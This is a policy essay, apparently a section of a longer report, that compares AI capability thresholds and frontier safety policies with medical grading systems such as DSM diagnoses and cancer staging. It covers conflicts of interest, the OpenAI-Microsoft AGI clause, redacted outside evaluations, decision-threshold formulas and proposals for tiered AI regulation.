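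The clearest evidence that money influences grading comes from hospital billing. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each category of illness, and more for severe categories. Silverman and Skinner (2004) tracked the share of pneumonia patients that hospitals put in the highest-paying category between 1989 and 1996. It rose by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals, 23 points in for-profit hospitals, and 37 points in hospitals that converted from non-profit to for-profit. Differences in how sick the patients had become probably don't explain this gap. The hospitals were applying categories that someone else had written, so the study is more relevant to AI evaluators than to the people who define thresholds.

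### The association's reply

The association defended its DSM-5 panels by pointing to its rules. Members had to disclose their industry ties, and while they worked on the manual they could take no more than $10,000 a year from industry and hold no more than $50,000 in drug company shares. In 2012 it reported that 72% of members had no industry ties during the previous year. That figure is compatible with Cosgrove and Krimsky's, because they also counted earlier ties, such as consulting that a member had given up to join the panel.

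The association's figure suggests its limits did some good. But they didn't cover unrestricted research grants, so a psychiatrist whose laboratory received half a million dollars from a company could still comply. Members could also return to consulting once the manual was finished.

The association has a commercial interest of its own, because it publishes the manual. DSM-5 cost $199 in hardback, and clinicians, students, lawyers and insurers needed the new edition. Allen Frances estimated that the association had spent $25 million on DSM-5, compared with $5 million on its predecessor, and accused it of rushing the book out to recover the money. Sales give the association a reason to publish new editions on time, but much less reason to require five symptoms for a diagnosis of depression rather than six, because the threshold doesn't affect the book's price.

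### Money in cancer staging

The best-known figures on industry ties in oncology concern treatment guidelines. Mitchell and colleagues (2016) found that, of 125 people who wrote leading American guidelines for breast, bowel, lung and prostate cancer, 86% had at least one financial tie to industry. Guideline authors recommend drugs by name, so companies have more reason to court them than the people who decide where stage II ends. The 86% figure therefore should not be applied to staging committees.

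Staging committees are also exposed to commercial influence. The drug company Eli Lilly, which sold chemotherapy for lung cancer, helped pay for the international database behind the seventh edition of the lung cancer staging rules. The staging committee said Lilly had no part in the analysis. The AJCC also let one company's gene test change a breast cancer patient's stage, which gave that company an advantage over its competitors.

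A sponsor of lung cancer staging has less to gain from trying to influence the results, because independent hospitals can check them on their own patients. Outsiders can test much less when a panel settles a symptom count by discussion.

### Which direction pays in AI

Drug companies usually gain from a wider diagnosis. AI developers can gain from either a higher or a lower capability rating, and one company may want both at once.

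A high rating helps developers sell a model and attract investors and staff. It also helps the companies that sell to those developers. Jensen Huang, who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. Consultancies that advise businesses on AI have more to sell if AGI is here.

Developers have a reason to call a model expert in an advertisement. They also have a reason to place it below a safety threshold in a risk report, because a higher rating costs them money and may attract regulators. Both statements can be true, since the model may be excellent at office work and poor at biology, but readers should ask for the same standard of evidence for each.

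Companies can also have commercial reasons to favor low safety thresholds. A developer can impress customers by announcing that a model is too dangerous to release widely. If a law requires expensive safeguards above some capability level, a rich company might also welcome a low threshold, because its smaller rivals can't afford the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made this kind of accusation about Anthropic's legislative proposals. The accusation is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would ask for the same laws.

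### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached large commercial consequences to the word "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms through the companies' public statements and press reports.

| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft received a licence only to "pre-AGI" technologies |
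| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end; its rights to research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first |
| April 2026 | No role in the published terms | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it run until 2030 |

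OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, since it could then keep its most valuable technology to itself. Microsoft had the opposite interest. Under the first version of the contract, OpenAI's own board would have decided whether the company was released from it, using a definition that included the debatable words "highly", "most" and "valuable".

The $100 billion test dealt with that problem by using a number accountants could check. But profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. If a price war halved OpenAI's margins, the same system would be further from counting as AGI. Investors had a sensible reason to want this definition, because it kept OpenAI from declaring AGI before they had been paid. But it was a poor measure of capability and should not have been treated as one outside the contract.

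The expert panel would have taken the final decision away from the company that benefited from it. However, the companies did not announce who would choose the experts, and in February 2026 they said the contractual definition had not changed. Such a panel would have been impartial, but not necessarily reliable without a rule for how many tasks a system must pass.

The new terms of April 27, 2026 removed the problem by making the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI can also sell all its services through other cloud companies, although its products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them.

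Four months later OpenAI released Astra, and respectable people began to argue that it was AGI. Had the October terms still applied, OpenAI could have used those arguments to reclaim its technology, and each expert's reading of "most economically valuable work" might have been worth billions of dollars to one side or the other.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if competitors do less. Anthropic's policies of 2024 and 2025 allowed this if another company had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, on the argument that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. Since version 3.0, the policy has covered the subject in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is still in version 3.4. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company now promised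 to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. According to Zinner, the policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google warned in the 2025 versions of its framework that whether it adopted the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

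The threshold in Meta's 2025 framework depended partly on what its competitors offered. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model stops being unique once a rival offers one that can do the same. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in January and below it in June, even if neither the model nor the wording had changed.

The case for these clauses is strongest when one model can substitute for another. If a would-be poisoner can already get full instructions from a rival's unguarded chatbot, a second unguarded chatbot adds little risk. The argument fails for accidents caused by the models themselves, because each model adds to the total risk. If two poorly controlled models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The developer of the second model nearly doubles the risk, even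 though its rival's model was already dangerous. Competitor clauses would be easier to defend if developers limited them to misuse.

The clauses also allow safeguards to weaken across the industry, because if every developer promises only to stay slightly ahead of the least careful one, each can relax its safeguards when that one does. Developers would be judging their rivals' safeguards with incomplete information and a financial reason to find them weak. Doctors have no such option, since a tumour's stage doesn't depend on which stages other hospitals treat.

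Karnofsky defended version 3.0 by arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise its promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also sees the policy as flexible by design, but argues that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. Mowshowitz has a point, because a developer that wants flexibility can say so at the start, and employees, customers and regulators can then decide how far to rely on its promises.

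### A threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, shortly before it sold shares to the public. The sale raised about $81 billion on November 19, according to the Associated Press. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the fullest public statement about this safety threshold was in a document written for people buying shares.

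It is not obvious whether Anthropic would have benefited more from finding that the threshold had been met or that it had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first filing as basing the core business plan on AI that speeds up its own development, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without such AI. An investor who accepts that plan would welcome news that the threshold had been met, but the same news could alarm regulators.

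The law also encourages disclosure, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that one of the dangers Anthropic listed was "existential risk to humanity". No comparable penalty applies to a vague risk report, which may explain why Anthropic was more forthcoming with investors than with readers of its risk reports. The statement's timing is also consistent with Anthropic wanting to look unstoppable.

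Anthropic also had a say in what outsiders could publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement for METR's October study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

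In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These protections are useful because readers at least know that something is missing.

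METR had found earlier redactions easier to accept. METR (2025) judged the redactions in a sabotage report justified on balance, and METR (2026) accepted all five redactions in a later report, including four that protected intellectual property. The October redactions covered most of the key evidence, and that evidence was also more open to interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores. With a range that wide, a company could choose the answer it preferred without stating anything false.

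The August risk report shows how much can depend on who edits the public version. In that version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private version also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But readers deciding whether to worry needed to know that Anthropic considered a larger acceleration plausible, and publishing that sentence seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a model.

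On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the full study without redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

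Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the study, since publication would help every developer speed up and so worsen the danger that METR was studying. That is a weaker reason for refusing a confidential reader, because METR's staff have already seen the evidence without apparent harm. A parliamentary committee may be worse at keeping secrets than a small team of evaluators, but it could appoint two or three technical advisers to read the study on its behalf.

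### Do the remedies work?

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but the evidence on it is among the most discouraging. Disclosure is often incomplete. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* reports that in ten studies that checked, 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed payments. Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the volunteer guessed high suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. Volunteers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice too little, so their estimates were higher than when they didn't know about it.

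Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had disclosed their conflicts of interest. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where doctors and AI developers have reputations to protect. Disclosure is still useful because it lets researchers count financial ties, and the DSM studies depended on it.

There is modest evidence for excluding people with conflicts of interest. Pham-Kanter (2014) found that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration whose only tie was to the company making a drug voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for advisers without ties. Advisers who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. But Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding every adviser with a conflict would not have changed the majority at any of the meetings they examined.

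These results suggest that panels should first exclude people tied to one interested company, and only then consider people who have ever had a grant. That would be difficult inside an AI company, where most of the people who understand the models own shares in the company. The survey of 16 employees that Anthropic relied on in February to place a model below its threshold had this weakness. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and questions. Anthropic could fix those problems, but it could not easily find 16 equally well-informed people with nothing to gain.

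Recusal can be enough, without exclusion, when a person's conflict affects only a few identifiable votes. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah raised the case of Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah asked ministers whether any conflict was too significant to manage through recusal. If most of an organisation's work concerns AI, a chair with such a conflict would have to step aside too often to do the job.

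Outside graders help only if they do not depend on the company they grade. Until 1974, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's until it also began charging the companies, and then rose to about the same level.

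An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the opposite change. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some of 473 factories for a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and faced random checks by a second team. Auditors in the new system became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories themselves polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. The experiment is still the strongest evidence for any of the remedies.

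METR's work for Anthropic meets only part of that standard. METR took no fee, but Anthropic chose its evaluator, controlled access and edited the published evidence. Anthropic can also decline to be tested. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that it did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. An AI version of the Gujarat system would need a common fund, a list of qualified evaluators, a body other than the developer to assign them, and a second team to repeat some of the tests. It would probably also need a law to stop companies from refusing evaluators until they get one they like. Lawmakers could let developers propose redactions but give the final decision to someone who has read the full report and has no stake in it.

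The last remedy is to separate the people who define a level from those who profit from it. Anthropic has partly done this. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested" and able to elect most of the board. But the chief executive owns shares and helps propose changes to the safety policy, and the board only has to consult the trust about them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic could strengthen the separation by requiring the trustees' consent to loosen a threshold.

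## Tying a grade to an action

The UICC and the AJCC define cancer stages such as IIIA, and other groups of specialists recommend surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for the patients in each stage. AI developers usually use one document to define capability thresholds and to set out what the company must do when a model reaches them.

### From a stage to a treatment

In the United States, many oncologists follow guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres that updates its advice several times a year. The guidelines start from the stage and add other facts that affect treatment, such as the tumour's mutations and whether the patient is fit enough for surgery. When Goldstraw and colleagues published the eighth edition's lung cancer stages, they warned that stage is only one guide to treatment and that doctors should look to trials before changing how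 they treat patients.

The treatment for a stage can change while the stage's definition stays the same. In 2017 the PACIFIC trial tested durvalumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, in patients with stage III lung cancer that surgeons could not remove. Patients who took it after chemotherapy and radiotherapy went a median of 16.8 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.6 months on a placebo. Guidelines soon recommended the drug, and the definition of stage III did not need to change.

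The stage can also change when the best treatment does not, which causes more trouble. In 2020 the ADAURA trial showed that the drug osimertinib helps patients with a particular mutation after lung cancer surgery. The trial accepted patients in stages IB to IIIA under the seventh edition. A patient with a T3 tumour and cancer in one central lymph node station was in stage IIIA in that edition, IIIB in the eighth and IIIA in the ninth. A doctor who looked only at the stage would have offered her the drug under the seventh and ninth editions but not under the eighth.

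A country also has to choose which staging rules to use. In its *Recommendation for the Working Group on Cancer Services* (2025), the Royal College of Pathologists tells British hospitals to use the UICC's rules where they differ from the AJCC's, unless there are specific clinical reasons not to. The differences are small but can affect treatment. The UICC (2025) does not round tumour measurements, while the AJCC rounds them to the nearest millimetre. A lung tumour of 30.3 millimetres with clean nodes is therefore stage IB under the UICC's rule and IA3 under the AJCC's. A hospital that offered osimertinib from stage IB upwards would offer it to this patient only if it used the UICC's rule.

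Separate committees can fall out of agreement, as they did over the T3 tumour. But the separation lets the staging committee correct a boundary without first deciding what every hospital should do about it.

### One diagnosis, several consequences

A DSM diagnosis has less protection of this kind. In the United States it can determine whether an insurer pays for treatment, help a child get extra support at school and influence a court's decision. When psychiatrists change the criteria for clinical reasons, they may change all of these outcomes at once.

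DSM-5 merged Asperger's disorder and several related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. Many families feared that their children would not meet the new criteria and would lose services. DSM-5 therefore states that anyone with a well-established diagnosis under the old criteria should receive the new one. This protected people who already had a diagnosis, but two children with the same symptoms could be treated differently if one had been diagnosed before the change.

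The consequences can be far more serious in court. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. Florida considered other evidence of disability only if a prisoner scored 70 or below on an IQ test, and one prisoner, Freddie Lee Hall, had scored 71. In 2014 the Court rejected Florida's rule because IQ scores have a margin of error of about five points. It cited the definition in DSM-5, which was written for clinicians. The ruling requires states to let a prisoner whose score falls within the margin of error present other evidence.

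AI thresholds are more like the DSM than like cancer staging. A single verdict can determine how tightly a company guards a model, whether it can release the model and what it has to tell investors. Even evaluators who only want to describe the model know that their answer may delay a product.

### How sure to be before acting

In 1975 the Boston physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, C the loss from treating someone who does not have it, and L the loss from failing to treat someone who does. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and not treating has an expected loss of pL. The doctor should treat when the second is larger, which means when

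p > C / (C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should treat above 50%. If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%, even though 99 of every 100 patients at that probability would be treated needlessly. If C is 4 and L is 1, the threshold is 80%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not.

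A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat, so *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The test is worth doing only between them. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing.

Suppose the test detects a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and that doing it costs R, in the same units as C and L. The two thresholds are then

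lower: (fC + R) / (fC + sL)

upper: ((1 − f)C − R) / ((1 − f)C + (1 − s)L)

If C is 1, L is 99, and a test with a cost of 0.05 catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between about 0.2% and 8%. Above 8%, the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so the test could not change the decision. If the test became slower or riskier and its cost rose to 0.8, it would not be worth doing first at any probability. Anthropic's slow laboratory trial in biology had this problem.

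Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the model has not been widely used, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors follow in practice. They attribute some of this gap to misuse of the model. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a blood thinner to prevent another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding the new clot, so entering that clot into the formula both as the disease and as the harm from leaving it untreated counts it twice.

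They solve this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of a clot must be to justify treatment. The threshold is the harm from treatment divided by the share of clots that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5%. Many guidelines instead classify a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell where those numbers came from.

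AI thresholds can lead to the same double counting, because some of them define a capability by the harm it could cause. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Suppose needless safeguards would cost a company 1, while a disaster would lose it 9 in lawsuits and lost business and lose everyone else 90. A company that counted only its own losses would add safeguards once the chance of a disaster without them reached 10%. The public would want it to count everyone's losses and act at 1%.

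### Opposite rules for doubtful cases

The American College of Surgeons (2021) gives physicians this rule for staging cancer: "If doubt between category values, assign less advanced". Registrars, who enter the cases in cancer registries, are not allowed to lower a category themselves. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, applies the same TNM rule in a simplified system for registries with incomplete records. If a record shows that lymph nodes are affected but not how many or where, the patient is given the lower of the possible stages.

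This rule will put some patients with advanced cancer in too low a stage, and they may have an operation that cannot cure them or miss a drug that could help. But the opposite rule could be worse for a patient whose scan shows an unexplained spot on another organ. If the doctor assumes the spot is a metastasis and it is harmless, the patient may lose the chance of a curative operation. If that mistake is four times as bad as a needless operation, the doctor should be at least 80% sure the spot is a metastasis before ruling out surgery. A low stage also doesn't have to settle the treatment, because the doctor can still biopsy the spot and can treat the patient more aggressively than the stage suggests.

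In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model that it could not confidently place below the threshold for biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the costs to its operations were reasonable. With C at 1 and L at 99, protecting a model when in doubt was the right rule. If 5 of 100 borderline models are dangerous, protecting all of them wastes 95 units on the safe models, while protecting none of them loses 495 units from the dangerous ones.

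The upward rule also has drawbacks. Classifiers block some legitimate biologists, and Anthropic's uncertainty weakened its case for wider action. If every new model gets the higher grade by default, people can no longer use the grade to tell which models are more dangerous.

When a system's grade is in doubt, several AI researchers favour the higher one. Toh and Jain would provisionally put a system one tier higher if its developer had not yet shown that it met the safety requirements of its own tier. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise building a margin of safety into each threshold and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. Developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence that a model needs them, a problem Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

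A developer that follows all this advice could apply the same caution twice, first by setting a low threshold and then by counting every doubtful model as above it. It would do better to choose one of these precautions and publish a number. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted when they could not "rule out" a dangerous ability, but nobody can rule one out completely. If one evaluator took the phrase to mean a probability below 10% and another took it to mean below 1%, the first would clear models that the second would not.

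In the Florida case, the Supreme Court called for more evidence about people near the line, much as Pauker and Kassirer would test between their two thresholds. AI developers can go further than a court or a surgeon by applying safeguards during testing and removing them if the model turns out to be harmless.

### From stages to risk calculators

Patients in the same stage get the same prognosis, even though they differ. A risk calculator combines several facts about one patient to estimate that patient's outcome. PREDICT, which British researchers built from the records of 5,694 women with breast cancer, uses the patient's age, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes and several other factors. It estimates her chance of surviving with and without chemotherapy.

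Doctors still need cut-points to act on the calculator's estimate. The breast unit in Cambridge recommends chemotherapy if it would raise a woman's chance of surviving ten years by more than 5 percentage points, discusses it if the gain is between 3 and 5, and advises against it if the gain is below 3. But these cut-points apply to the benefit of treatment, which is what the doctor and patient care about, and a hospital can change them without redefining the disease.

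Oncologists have moved only partway from stages to calculators. In 2016 the AJCC published 16 criteria for deciding which calculators to endorse, but it kept its stages. According to UICC, the AJCC now publishes both anatomical stages and prognostic groups, which combine the extent of the cancer with other predictors. Registries still need the stages because old records often lack the facts that a calculator needs.

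Risk calculators can also be wrong about a whole population. In 2013 American cardiologists began recommending statins, which lower cholesterol, to many people with a calculated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of at least 7.5%. Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook soon reported that the calculator overestimated the risk by 75% to 150% in several large groups. Newer equations give lower estimates. Diao and colleagues (2024) calculated that adopting them would reduce the number of Americans taking or eligible for statins by about 14 million, even if the treatment thresholds stayed the same.

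### Anthropic moves from levels to reports

Anthropic's first safety policy matched each level with a set of safeguards, much as a table might match cancer stages with treatments, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It defined the safeguards for the early levels in detail but left those for ASL-4 and above mostly blank, to fill in once it understood stronger models better.

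Anthropic says this approach partly worked. The fixed requirement led its staff to build better classifiers, and other companies adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic also says that the levels were ambiguous, governments acted slowly, and a company acting alone could not meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

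Version 3.0, in February 2026, split the old table into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, including a security standard meant to stop states from stealing models. Anthropic describes the remaining danger in regular risk reports, where it estimates both the total risk and how much its own models add. GovAI notes that the reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk.

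The best argument for the change is that it gives Anthropic less reason to deny that a model has reached a high level. Under the old policy, admitting this could force Anthropic to pause. A report doesn't automatically trigger a pause, and it can describe danger that rises gradually rather than starting at one point. GovAI compares three options: keep the promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. It prefers the third because using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its model added.

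GovAI's researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, also set out the case against the new policy. Dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that other companies and governments would notice. Anthropic could now report that the risk is too high, justify releasing the model anyway and attract much less attention. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds the stricter ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Other companies could copy the weaker promises without publishing the reports.

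Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, partly because Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. But they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must obtain an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the report is significantly redacted. If the company relies partly on the argument that its model adds little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

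A risk report is harder to check than a medical calculator. Two doctors who enter the same facts into PREDICT get the same answer, and either can compare it with what happened to past patients. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's report, because much of the evidence is private and much of the reasoning depends on judgement. The Cambridge breast unit also says which result leads to chemotherapy, while the published accounts of Anthropic's policy don't include an overall level of risk at which the company must stop.

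The committee that defines cancer stages can leave out treatment decisions because guideline groups and hospitals make them. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have no comparable body to act on them. GovAI argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for laws to solve it.

### Three ways to put tiers into law

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building AGI until they can control it. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, later revised) proposes five tiers with legal duties for each. The EU AI Act already attaches duties to one measurement, training compute. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out a third approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for laws on the most advanced models.

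| | Aguirre's tiers | EU AI Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | How many of three properties are strong; computation above a cap | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Training or internal use of a new frontier model; capability thresholds |
| Who decides | National authorities; countries jointly for the cap | The developer reports, and the Commission rules | Government agencies or testers they license |
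| What follows | Anything from no duties to a ban | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Assessments, outside testing, a waiting period and possible blocks |
| How to move down | Show that the system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable | Rebut the presumption, or ask for reassessment | The waiting period expires |

#### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre proposes basing a developer's duties on how many of three properties are strong in its system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If none is strong, the developer would have no duties. If one is strong, the developer might need a safety case before release. If two are strong, the developer would have to register the system before training and pass independent audits before release. If all three are strong, the developer would need approval for its safety plan before training and would have to show before release, among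 other things, that the system has an off switch nobody can remove. Any model that exceeds 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use, would be illegal unless countries agreed to raise the cap.

Counting strong properties has the same weakness as counting symptoms of depression, because both give every item equal weight. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. He lists MuZero, a program that learns to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it one tier higher, though few people would consider it more dangerous. He acknowledges a related problem, that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Toh and Jain avoid the weakness of counting by using the highest tier that any one measure indicates, much as a single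 distant metastasis puts a lung cancer patient in stage IV.

Developers would also have to predict a system's properties to know, before training, which duties apply. They can calculate its compute in advance, but a fixed cap on compute goes out of date. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations using a tenth of the compute. The international agency he proposes could lower the cap to compensate, or raise it if researchers could prove that larger systems were safe.

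Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. They could return to ordinary liability by making the system weaker, narrower or less able to act alone, or by proving that it was controllable. An agency, or an auditor it accredits, would have to approve the evidence. A developer could also qualify for ordinary liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute caps, which would require only a credible estimate. These options would give companies a reason to design less dangerous systems.

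#### The EU's presumption

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must offer new reasons.

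When there is doubt, the law thus places a model in the higher category, but it lets the developer prove that the model doesn't belong there. This approach suits a crude measurement because testing a model is a modest burden compared with banning it. A large model may be harmless, but many such false alarms are acceptable if they lead only to testing. The same threshold would be a poor basis for a ban.

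#### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that these companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release or further training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

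Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not improved to match. The plan would also make a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so they bind the company even less than its safety policy does.

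The plan lets a government decide whether to block a model, which answers the main objection to Anthropic's own policy. Toh and Jain would go further and have independent evaluators certify the tiers, because developers' ratings lack outside checks and regulators tend to be slow. But the waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and much depends on how the law defines that phrase. If it meant a 10% improvement over the previous model, a company could make ten improvements of 5% each, end up 63% ahead and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

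An earlier draft suggests how severe the harm might have to be. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential proposal, obtained by Politico, that would allow models to be blocked if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits are far lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They still need a probability, because a 1% chance of 60 deaths should not necessarily lead to the same decision as a 90% chance.

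Aguirre and Amodei also disagree about how far complying with regulation should protect a company from liability. Aguirre would eventually let compliance protect a company from the strictest liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stronger laws. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei's position is safer while the tests remain unreliable, because it still gives a company a reason to fix a danger that it knows about but the official tests missed.

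#### Moving a model down

The EU has the clearest procedure for moving a model to a lower tier. Stanton's summary of Amodei's five principles mentions none. Without one, regulators may hesitate to put a model they are unsure about in a high tier, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

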